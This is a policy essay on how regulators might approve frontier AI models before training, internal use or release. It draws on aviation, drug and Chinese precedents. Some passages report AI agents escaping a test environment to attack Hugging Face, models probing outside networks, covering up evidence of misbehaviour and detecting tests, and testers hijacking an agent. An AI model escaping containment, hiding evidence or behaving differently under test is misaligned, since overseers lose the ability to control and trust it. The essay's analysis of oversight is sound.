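Requiring approval before training probably would not have prevented the attack either, unless the conditions of approval also covered later tests. Officials would have judged a plan months earlier, when nobody knew how the finished agents would behave together. Requiring approval for internal deployment might also have failed to prevent it, since a company could argue that testing a model is not deploying it.

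The more direct problem was that the agents could get out of the test. An outside inspector could have tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment, or asked whether agents could leave messages for one another. An inspector who relied on OpenAI's documents would have wrongly believed, as OpenAI did, that the agents were isolated. OpenAI did not conclude that its agents were the likely attackers until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A regulator that depended on OpenAI's reports would have found out even later. OpenAI has since paused some of its training without being ordered to.

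Besides July's break-in, the industry's recent lapses include models that escaped their test environments and probed outside networks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

### Objections to approving internal steps

A regulator will almost certainly notice a public release, but it may not know that a company has started using a new model internally, because customers and journalists can't report on a model they haven't seen. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protections essential for this reason, and note that SB 53 includes them while the RAISE Act doesn't. Without inspectors or informants, a ban on unapproved internal use would mainly restrict companies that report such use honestly.

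Regulators also have no obvious point at which to require approval. Engineers may retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools, and make several versions for different jobs. If a company started 50 experiments a day and each needed a 30-day review, 1,500 applications would be waiting at any time. Most would involve no new danger. A regulator could exempt small changes, but many small changes can add up to a large one, and the company would decide which were small.

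Companies also reasonably fear for their trade secrets. An application to train a model would describe its design and data, so a government office that collected these from every developer would attract spies. Kwon and Casper answer that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already protect confidential information, though doing the same for AI would take secure facilities and trained staff. Ropes & Gray raises a similar concern about the June order's 30-day access period, whose protections the government and developers still had to negotiate.

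The hardest objection to requiring approval before training is that the regulator would have only a forecast of what the model will be able to do. It might refuse a harmless model or approve one that turned out to be dangerous. That is a good reason not to base the decision mainly on the forecast. It doesn't weaken the case for checking security, because a company can show before training that its data center is hard to break into.

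### Notice, checkpoints and approved containment

Some designs give a regulator influence before release without requiring approval for every experiment. The lightest is advance notice of a large training run, in which a developer would tell the authority how much compute it planned to use, where, with what security, and what abilities it expected the model to have. The authority would then know that the model existed and could ask to test it later. New York's registration requirement gives officials less information. Large developers must file a statement and renew it every two years, from which officials learn who the companies are but not which models they use internally.

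Requiring approval at capability checkpoints, like the reviews during training in *Certified Safe*, would mean making decisions during the run. Testers could examine the unfinished model each time the compute used doubled. For the imaginary model, checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25 operations would come after about 12, 23, 46 and 93 days. Training could continue during the tests and stop only if a version crossed a set limit. At $1.62 per chip-hour, 25,000 idle chips would cost almost $1 million a day, so a 30-day halt could add nearly a third to the cost of the run. The company might reduce the loss by giving the chips other work, but it would still need an answer within days, and the regulator would need staff ready to provide one.

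The checkpoints would have to continue after the original run, since later training and new tools can add abilities. Kwon and Casper suggest other triggers, such as a pattern of worrying incidents or connecting a model to a sensitive system. They warn that companies may train models to pass the tests.

Alternatively, a regulator could approve the containment instead of the model. It would certify the company's computers and procedures, checking whether agents could reach the internet, who could copy the weights, and who was monitoring the system. Within those limits, the company could run as many experiments as it liked. American regulators similarly register and inspect laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens. An inspector at an AI company would learn how its network was arranged but would not usually need to know its training methods, so the threat to trade secrets would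 be smaller.

This design fits training and testing better than everyday internal use. A coding agent is useful because it can change the company's real software, so sealing it off completely would remove that benefit. Containment that holds one model might fail against a more capable one, so an approval should state the level of ability it covers. For everyday use, Kwon and Casper mention limiting the total computing a model may use internally until the developer meets the safety requirements. Officials could measure computing use fairly easily, but a small amount might be enough for a dangerous task.

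A regulator would also need regular information about the models in use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies disclose a model's capabilities, how they use it, its safety measures, and who is responsible for decisions about it. The paper weighs the benefits of each disclosure against the risks, and suggests that companies could use the list for public documents or for private reports like those California requires. The list could improve those reports without any new approval requirement, but regulators would still have to check whether the disclosures were true.

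Kwon and Casper also suggest that a regulator could block a company's public releases until it showed that its internal use followed the rules. This would give the government some influence over what companies do before release, but only for companies that had something to release.

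## Where the regulator's evidence comes from

A regulator reviewing an unreleased model can't observe how the public uses it, so most of its evidence has to come from the developer or through the developer's cooperation. The main sources are the developer's test results, a safety case, the regulator's own tests, outside evaluations, and records of how the developer's staff used the model internally.

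### What an approver could look at

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing its abilities, the safety tests and the safeguards. The developer chooses the tests, runs them and writes up the results. Scores depend heavily on the setup. A model that fails a hacking task in a plain chat window may pass it with a code editor and 20 attempts. OpenAI accepts this, and its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what a good evaluation report should disclose, including the model's tools, the methods testers used to draw out its abilities, and the checks on the results. A regulator could require all of this in an application.

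Khan objects that under OpenAI's blueprint the developer would write its own report and decide what to leave out as a trade secret. She recommends a fixed list of contents, a confidential unredacted copy for the regulator, and someone to rule on disputed redactions.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one claim and divides it into smaller ones that a reviewer can check. Suppose the claim is that a hosted chatbot won't give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The developer might argue that the model lacks the knowledge, and support this with trials on novices. Or it might argue that the safeguards work even though the model has the knowledge, which would require evidence from people who had tried to break them. The second argument fails for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards.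 A system card with the same test scores might not make clear that the model's safety depends on the safeguards staying in place.

Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But a safety case is unreliable if the people writing it are unwilling to find problems. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the plane was safe anyway and had missed the fire hazard.

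Records of internal use, including logs of a model's actions, alerts from monitoring software and incident reports, show what the model did when people were relying on it for work. The volume of these records makes them hard to review. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, and that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident. The logs also need protection from the models they describe. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

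| Evidence | Who controls access | Who controls the time | Who chooses the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System card | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Safety case | Developer, unless the regulator can demand the underlying evidence | Developer before filing, regulator afterwards | Developer; the regulator may ask for more |
| Government tests under today's agreements | Developer | Mostly the developer's release schedule | Government testers |
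| Government tests under a licensing law | The law | The law's deadline | Regulator |
| Third-party evaluation | Developer, by contract | The contract | Evaluator, within an agreed scope |
| Records of internal use | Developer | Developer, which decides how long to keep them | None; a reviewer can only choose which records to read |

Models can detect tests, which weakens test evidence no matter who collects it, so a regulator can't solve the problem just by replacing the company's testers with its own.

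### Testing by CAISI and the UK institute

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The UK AI Security Institute works with developers on similar voluntary terms. Neither body can require access to a model or block its release.

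Both companies described the work in September 2025. OpenAI gave the UK institute unreleased versions of its safeguards and models that did not refuse harmful requests, and let it switch off individual protections. Starting in May, the institute attacked the defences against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

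CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers had first thought useless to attackers because of other protections. By combining them with a trick that hijacked the model, CAISI's testers could take over the agent's computer session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early, but it found the flaws by attacking the public version, so a review that ended on launch day would have missed them.

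Anthropic reported that the two institutes had found a general method for getting past its safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of just blocking that method. These accounts show that government testers can find faults that skilled developers miss. But the accounts come from the companies, which had little reason to publicise a fault they had left unfixed.

Such access can end abruptly, as the UK institute found when it lost Claude Fable in June 2026. The results also depend on the test conditions. According to OpenAI, the institute has tested the company's models with internet access on and the filters against hacking off, to measure what the models could do under conditions closer to a real attack. Such a test measures the danger if someone steals the model or defeats its filters. To judge the hosted product, an approver would also need a score from a test with the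 filters on.

### What private evaluators could and couldn't see

Limited access has constrained private evaluators since the first tests of this kind. The group that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 without the final version of the model or the ability to retrain it. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the group said it would need both to judge the model's risky abilities reliably.

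Pre-release access was still brief in September 2026. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks for 10 business days, through the same kind of remote connection that customers use. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR assessed how much the model would speed up AI research and did not check whether Anthropic had complied with its own safety policy.

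Outside testers have been more productive when working inside a company. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, later did the same at OpenAI. Both companies had invited the attacks, which revealed weaknesses their own staff had missed.

Companies have also kept evidence out of published evaluations. Sato, a METR employee, listed what his organisation had removed from its report on GPT-5. The removed material included long extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. He said none of it affected the conclusions.

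### The Boeing 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* and Anthropic both take the FAA's approval process as a model. The FAA relies heavily on the manufacturers it regulates. It authorizes some Boeing employees, whom Boeing still pays, to check the company's designs on the agency's behalf. This saves the agency from hiring thousands of engineers, and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than government staff do.

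The 737 MAX was a new version of a plane from the 1960s, with larger engines mounted farther forward. The engines tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and only when acceleration was unusually high. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, dropped the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor measuring the plane's angle to the airflow could now make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

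The FAA did not fully understand the change. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency had at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The Seattle Times reported that the safety analysis Boeing gave the agency still contained the 0.6-degree figure. Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed because the officials responsible for pilot training believed the software operated only in rare high-speed conditions. Boeing had a financial motive to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator sessions.

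In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but a House committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. A badly calibrated sensor had repeatedly triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault but let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. That December, the agency's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX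 three days later, after China, the European Union and others had already grounded it, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Indonesian investigators found nine factors behind the first crash, including reliance on one sensor, information missing from the manual and poor maintenance. An international panel convened by the FAA found that the agency received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not share it with each other. The House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight". An advisory committee to the Transportation Secretary disagreed in part and defended delegation as sound. Both positions are compatible with the view that delegation might have worked if the FAA had learned of the 2016 redesign and had itself checked the assumption about pilots' reactions.

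In December 2020, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose software that moves flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must now approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on the agency's behalf, and must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical systems. The law also strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

The reforms did not quickly fix Boeing's problems. An expert group required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's delegated staff could still face retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts.

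An AI company could leave a regulator with outdated evidence without lying. Staff might describe a model accurately in March, and a different team might add tools and train it further in May without anyone updating the description in the regulator's file. Someone at the company would need to have a duty to keep the application up to date, and the regulator would need some way to check that the model awaiting release is the one that was tested.

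### How the drug regulator checks its applicants

Drug companies run their own trials too, but the FDA gets far more of the underlying data than the aviation agency got on MCAS. For the main trials, the company specifies the outcome it will measure and its statistical method before it sees the results. FDA statisticians can then rerun the analysis on patient records and check, for example, whether a benefit disappears when they count patients who dropped out as failures.

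Visits to trial sites can also expose fake records. Inspectors examining a study of the antibiotic Ketek in about 24,000 patients visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients and found fabricated records. She later went to prison. Recalculating the data alone might not have exposed her.

An AI regulator would likewise want the transcript of every test run, including runs that the company abandoned. Suppose a test wrongly passes an unsafe model one time in 20. A company that tried 20 independent versions would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one pass, which it could truthfully report. Requiring companies to register each test before running it would prevent this, but developers test constantly and would need an exemption for everyday experiments. The exemption would have to exclude any test that the company planned to cite.

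### Evaluators inside the companies

In his essay of September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same with "employee-like access". The arrangement resembles bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic made this comparison itself but conceded that it was imperfect. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the government, the evaluators are there by invitation.

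Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic announced on September 18, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The two already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work. In an open letter reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

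Anthropic's arrangement with METR is stronger. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and about the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks or incidents. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object publicly without revealing what it had to remove, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in its lowest tier need approval to publish.

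The first results appeared on November 5. In August, before the September promise, METR had begun to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but it conceded that the public had to rely on its judgment much more than was ideal.

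In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. A regulator who had read only Anthropic's report would not have known about this disagreement. A regulator with legal access could also have seen the redacted evidence, so the dispute over trade secrets mainly limits what the public can learn.

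OpenAI's version started later and gives evaluators less. On November 16 it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they may speak to |
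| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, followed by a planned test of its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It refused payment, will publish a list of the requests that OpenAI declined, and will give the full report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't make Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless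 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program does not meet Altman's pledge.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, that talking with employees helps outsiders find what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

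Employees may be reluctant to speak anyway. That autumn OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, and two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report reprinted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, an employee who reads about the case has a reason to wait for permission before talking to an assessor.

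No results from OpenAI's assessors had appeared by early December. The comparison with Anthropic suggests that a promise of access means little until the contract specifies which people, records and findings it covers. A statute could set those terms for every company, which would stop a developer from offering the strictest evaluator the narrowest contract.

### Which remedies would help

Legal access to the model and the raw test data would help most, because every other check depends on it. It would also raise the risk of theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. A regulator holding several companies' unreleased weights would attract more capable attackers, so its testers should probably work on the developers' machines where they can.

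If the regulator chose the tests, a company couldn't select the ones most favorable to its model, but someone should also check the regulator's choices. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the cyber standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends adding federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. The centers' contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Adding them would lengthen each review, but they already have secure buildings and cleared staff.

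Penalties for false statements work best against deliberate deception. SB 53 already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, after admitting that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But a jury acquitted the only person prosecuted, the chief technical pilot, who had written in a private message that he had lied to regulators "unknowingly". A law could make ignorance a weaker excuse by requiring a senior executive to certify that the company had searched for contrary test results.

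Whistleblower protection can help employees reveal what a file leaves out, such as a failed test or a model that staff use secretly. It should cover employees who talk to authorized evaluators as well as those who report to the government. It can't replace inspection, because employees may not recognise a danger or may not report one they know about. The Boeing staff who knew of the slow simulator response apparently didn't report it.

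METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026 and does much of its testing unpaid, which protects its independence but leaves public safety dependent on donors. If developers instead paid a fee to the regulator, and the regulator chose and paid the testers, a company could no longer hire a lenient one. Five frontier developers splitting the roughly $100 million a year that Congress considered for CAISI would each pay about $20 million, a small fraction of the cost of building a leading model. The fee should be the same whether the model passes or fails, and the regulator should collect it yearly, as the FDA does with most of its fees.

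## Standards of proof, errors and deadlines

Even with good evidence, a regulator has to decide how much doubt to accept. It can approve a dangerous model or refuse a safe one. With the same evidence, making the first mistake rarer makes the second more common. More testing can reduce both errors, but it delays the public's access to safe models.

Officials have reasons to fear one error more than the other. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on drug regulation, argues that the FDA leans towards delay because newspapers can name the victims of a bad drug. Patients who die because the agency turned down a good drug never learn that it would have saved them, and they lie in an "invisible graveyard". An AI regulator would have a similar reason for caution. It would also face pressure to approve models, because a few rich companies would be asking for a quick answer and most of the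 people at risk wouldn't know that an application existed. A written rule for weighing the two errors would make it easier to notice when officials gave in to either pressure.

### When approval is worth the risk

Suppose that releasing a model would bring the public benefits worth $2 billion, called B, in the year before a newer model replaces it. Suppose also that the release could lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, called L, and that the probability of this is p. The public gains B with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so the expected result of approval is (1 − p)B − pL. Refusal brings neither the gain nor the loss. Approval is therefore the better choice when (1 − p)B is larger than pL, which is the same as saying that B is larger than p(B + L). The regulator should approve when:

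p < B / (B + L)

With these numbers the limit is 2 divided by 1,002, or about 0.2 percent. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster would pass, and one with a 1 in 100 chance would not. The limit rises to about 2 percent if the disaster would cost $100 billion, and falls to 0.02 percent if it would cost $10 trillion.

B and L are easy to get wrong. B should include only what the public loses if the regulator refuses. If refusal means a three-month wait while the developer repairs the model, B is about $500 million and the limit drops to 0.05 percent. L should include only the harm the release would add. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, refusal prevents little, so L is smaller and the limit is higher.

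The rule also treats a trillion-dollar loss as 500 times as bad as a two-billion-dollar one. The larger loss may be much worse than that, since a country can't insure against it and the victims may not be the people who benefited. A regulator who takes that view should set the limit lower. The FRONTIER Act has a similar test, which compares a model's expected benefits with its catastrophic risk but includes no numbers.

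### Fifteen hundred clean trials

To be 95 percent confident that the probability of failure is below 0.2 percent, the regulator needs 1,500 trials without a failure. That is 3 divided by 0.002, using the rule of three that statisticians also apply to drug side effects.

Part of that number comes from the standard of proof. A regulator could act on its best estimate instead of demanding 95 percent confidence. If it began by treating every value of p as equally likely, its estimate after n clean trials would be 1/(n + 2), and about 500 trials would be enough. The 95 percent standard accounts for the other thousand.

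The larger difficulty is that each trial in this calculation must be an event that could have ended in the disaster, such as the release of a comparable model to a comparable public, and nobody can run 1,500 of those. Testers send the model prompts instead. If it refuses 1,500 requests for help with a weapon, they can put its failure rate below about 0.2 percent per request, but an attacker who sent 1,000 requests could still have an 86 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The test also provides no evidence of how often such an answer would lead to a disaster.

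Even as evidence about prompts, the tests rarely meet the rule of three's two conditions, which are that trials be representative and independent. They aren't representative because testers can't sample requests that attackers haven't written yet, and because models can detect tests. They often aren't independent because many prompts are variations on the same idea. If testers produce 1,500 prompts by rewording 50 ideas, they have closer to 50 trials. The limit they can claim is then about 6 percent, 30 times the 0.2 percent that 1,500 independent trials would support.

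Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a model produces a working attack on a hospital network during a test, that proves it is capable of one. A regulator could reasonably refuse a model because of a single serious failure. To approve a model, the regulator needs a reason to expect that failures will stay rare, such as a safety case showing that the model lacks the knowledge needed for such attacks. Clean test results should be only part of that case.

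### What economists learned from drugs

Economists have studied this trade-off in drug approval for half a century. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) examined the 1962 law that made firms prove that a drug works. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs, and he estimated that its net cost was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. Other economists disputed how much of the decline the law caused, because the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries. The study is still good evidence that stricter approval requirements can reduce the supply of new products. It is weaker evidence about AI, where approval would mainly be meant to prevent rare disasters, not to save customers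 from wasting money.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated how strict a drug trial should be for each of 25 leading causes of death in the United States. The usual trial gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing. They scored the harm from a useless drug's side effects at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. For the harm of rejecting a good drug, they used the severity of the disease, which was 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer, based on national data on death and disability. They then calculated the trial size and pass mark that would minimize expected harm, including the harm to patients who wait longer when a trial is larger.

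For pancreatic cancer, the best trial would have 1,027 patients in each group and would pass a useless drug 27.9 percent of the time, because dying patients have little to lose. For prostate cancer, it would have 2,414 in each group and pass a useless drug 1.2 percent of the time. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. By these figures, the FDA's single threshold is too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

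Montazerhodjat and Lo also ran the calculation backwards, to find the disease for which a usual trial would be the right one. For a trial that detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, this was a disease with about 17,500 American patients and a severity of 0.02, milder than any of the 25 they studied. Outsiders could check an AI regulator in the same way. If it insisted on a risk below one in a million for a model worth $2 billion, it would be acting as though the disaster would cost about $2 quadrillion, more than 15 years of the world's economic output. That figure might be defensible for human extinction, but it would be hard to defend for a cyberattack.

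### Deciding without a base rate

The drug calculation starts with a probability that the drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo set it at 50 percent and noted that results from earlier trials could replace that guess. AI regulators have no comparable record. No AI release has caused a trillion-dollar disaster, but even 100 releases without one would show only that the rate was probably below 3 percent per release, and weaker models are a poor guide to stronger ones.

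The probability of danger that examiners assume before a test can matter as much as the test. Suppose that safe models always pass and dangerous ones pass one time in ten. If examiners start out believing that 1 model in 100 is dangerous, a pass lowers the probability to 0.1 percent, and they should approve. If they start out believing that half of all models are dangerous, a pass lowers it only to 9 percent, and they should refuse. The examiners have no experiment that can show which starting belief is right.

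A regulator in this position could publish its assumptions and repeat the calculation over a range of them. Sometimes the decision would be the same throughout, for instance because the model could do nothing that older ones couldn't. If the decision changed with the assumptions, it would depend on who had the burden of proof. The developer would lose if it had to show that the model was safe, but would win under Anthropic's draft bill, which requires officials to persuade a judge that the model is dangerous. Since the evidence on new models will often be this uncertain, legislators probably affect more decisions by assigning the burden of proof than by choosing the exact limit.

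### Review clocks

A law that sets a review deadline needs to say whether an application is approved or refused if examiners haven't finished by then. An unfinished review leaves the estimated probability of disaster close to where it was at the start. If the limit is 0.2 percent, approval is the right default when examiners would have estimated 0.05 percent before the review, and refusal is the right default when they would have estimated 1 percent. A legislature that makes approval the default is therefore assuming that a typical application is safe enough without review, although it created the review because it doubted this.

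The default also determines what happens when the agency is short of staff. Suppose a full review takes ten examiners 30 days, and the agency has 30 examiners, about as many people as CAISI employed in July 2026. If five developers apply in the same week, the agency can fully review three models and ignore two, or put six examiners on each of the five. If silence means consent, two models that nobody examined could go on sale on day 31, or all five could go on sale after hurried reviews. If silence means refusal, two developers wait until about day 60, and the public loses roughly $167 million per model from that month's delay, assuming each model would bring $2 billion a year in benefits. Khan objects that consent by default, which OpenAI's blueprint includes, reverses the usual logic of precaution.

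Cutting the agency's budget would weaken review if a missed deadline counts as approval, so companies would gain from understaffing. If companies must instead wait for an answer before they can sell, cuts would delay them, and they would want the agency to have more staff. Drug makers were in that position in 1992, when they agreed to pay the FDA fees in return for targets on review times.

Whether an agency's silence at the deadline counts as consent or refusal, the rule can be abused. If silence means consent, a developer can apply when the agency is busiest, or send thousands of pages just before the deadline. The agency then needs the power to stop the clock until the file is complete, which Frances Kelsey used with thalidomide. But an agency with that power can keep asking for more documents, which in effect makes refusal the default. If silence means refusal, officials can avoid blame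 by never deciding, and the developer has no decision to appeal.

One compromise is to give the regulator a fixed period and a single extension, which it must justify in writing. If it still hasn't decided, the company can ask a court to order a decision, but not an approval. The Gottheimer bill also allows an extension, but it lets the developer deploy if the extension ends without a decision. The default could also depend on how reversible the step is, so that a missed deadline would permit a hosted preview but never the publication of weights. The 30 days in Trump's June order don't work as a review deadline, because the order gives officials no formal decision to make.

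### China's pass marks

China already runs an approval system with explicit pass marks. Its interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register with regulators and pass a security assessment before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* says this generally covers every public chatbot and image generator. China's older register of algorithms is largely a formality, but filing a large model is much harder and involves several rounds of direct testing by the authorities.

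The usual yardstick is a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since November 1, 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes it as the de facto benchmark for registering a large model. A company assembles a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk and updates it at least once a month. It also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and the other of questions it should answer. The standard's suggested checks are these:

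| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers are free of the 31 risks | At least 1,000 questions by hand, and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent |
| The model refuses forbidden questions | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| The model answers permitted questions | At least 300 | Refuses at most 5 percent |
| Training data is free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | At least 4,000 items by hand, and a tenth of the data by software | At least 96 percent by hand, 98 percent by software |

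The second and third checks limit both kinds of error in individual answers. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and culture, so a company can't pass by training its chatbot to avoid those subjects altogether.

The authorities have asked for more than these minimums. In 2024 companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Officials also asked the models their own questions, including some about President Xi Jinping, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Euronews (2024). An employee of a company in Hangzhou described months of trial and error, according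 to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*.

The system has nevertheless approved services quickly. The number of registered services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025, in China Daily), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By October 31, 2026, it had reached 1,245, including 133 added in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications built on models already filed. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these are counts of services, not of models or companies. In Beijing, officials said in February that they had cut the average filing time to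 two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

These totals include only successful filings. Without knowing how many applications were refused or abandoned, nobody outside the government can estimate how many harmless services the system has kept off the market.

The tests are largely about political and social content. The first group of risks in the standard concerns violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power or harming the national image. The second group covers discrimination, and the rest deal with matters such as trade secrets, privacy and unreliable advice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said that some risks in an earlier version are widely recognised abroad, while others are specific to Chinese censorship. None of the 31 entries specifically covers help with biological weapons,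 help with hacking, or a model's escape from human control, although a catch-all entry includes anything else the law prohibits.

The pass mark would also be useless against such dangers, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for insults but not for instructions on making a weapon. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests that the existing assessments and monitoring could be extended to more severe threats. China could probably reuse its offices, filing procedures and experience of testing models, but it would need a different kind of test and examiners able to judge it. The two-month average for checking political answers is therefore weak evidence that a regulator could check for catastrophic abilities in the same time.

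### India's two-week permission rule

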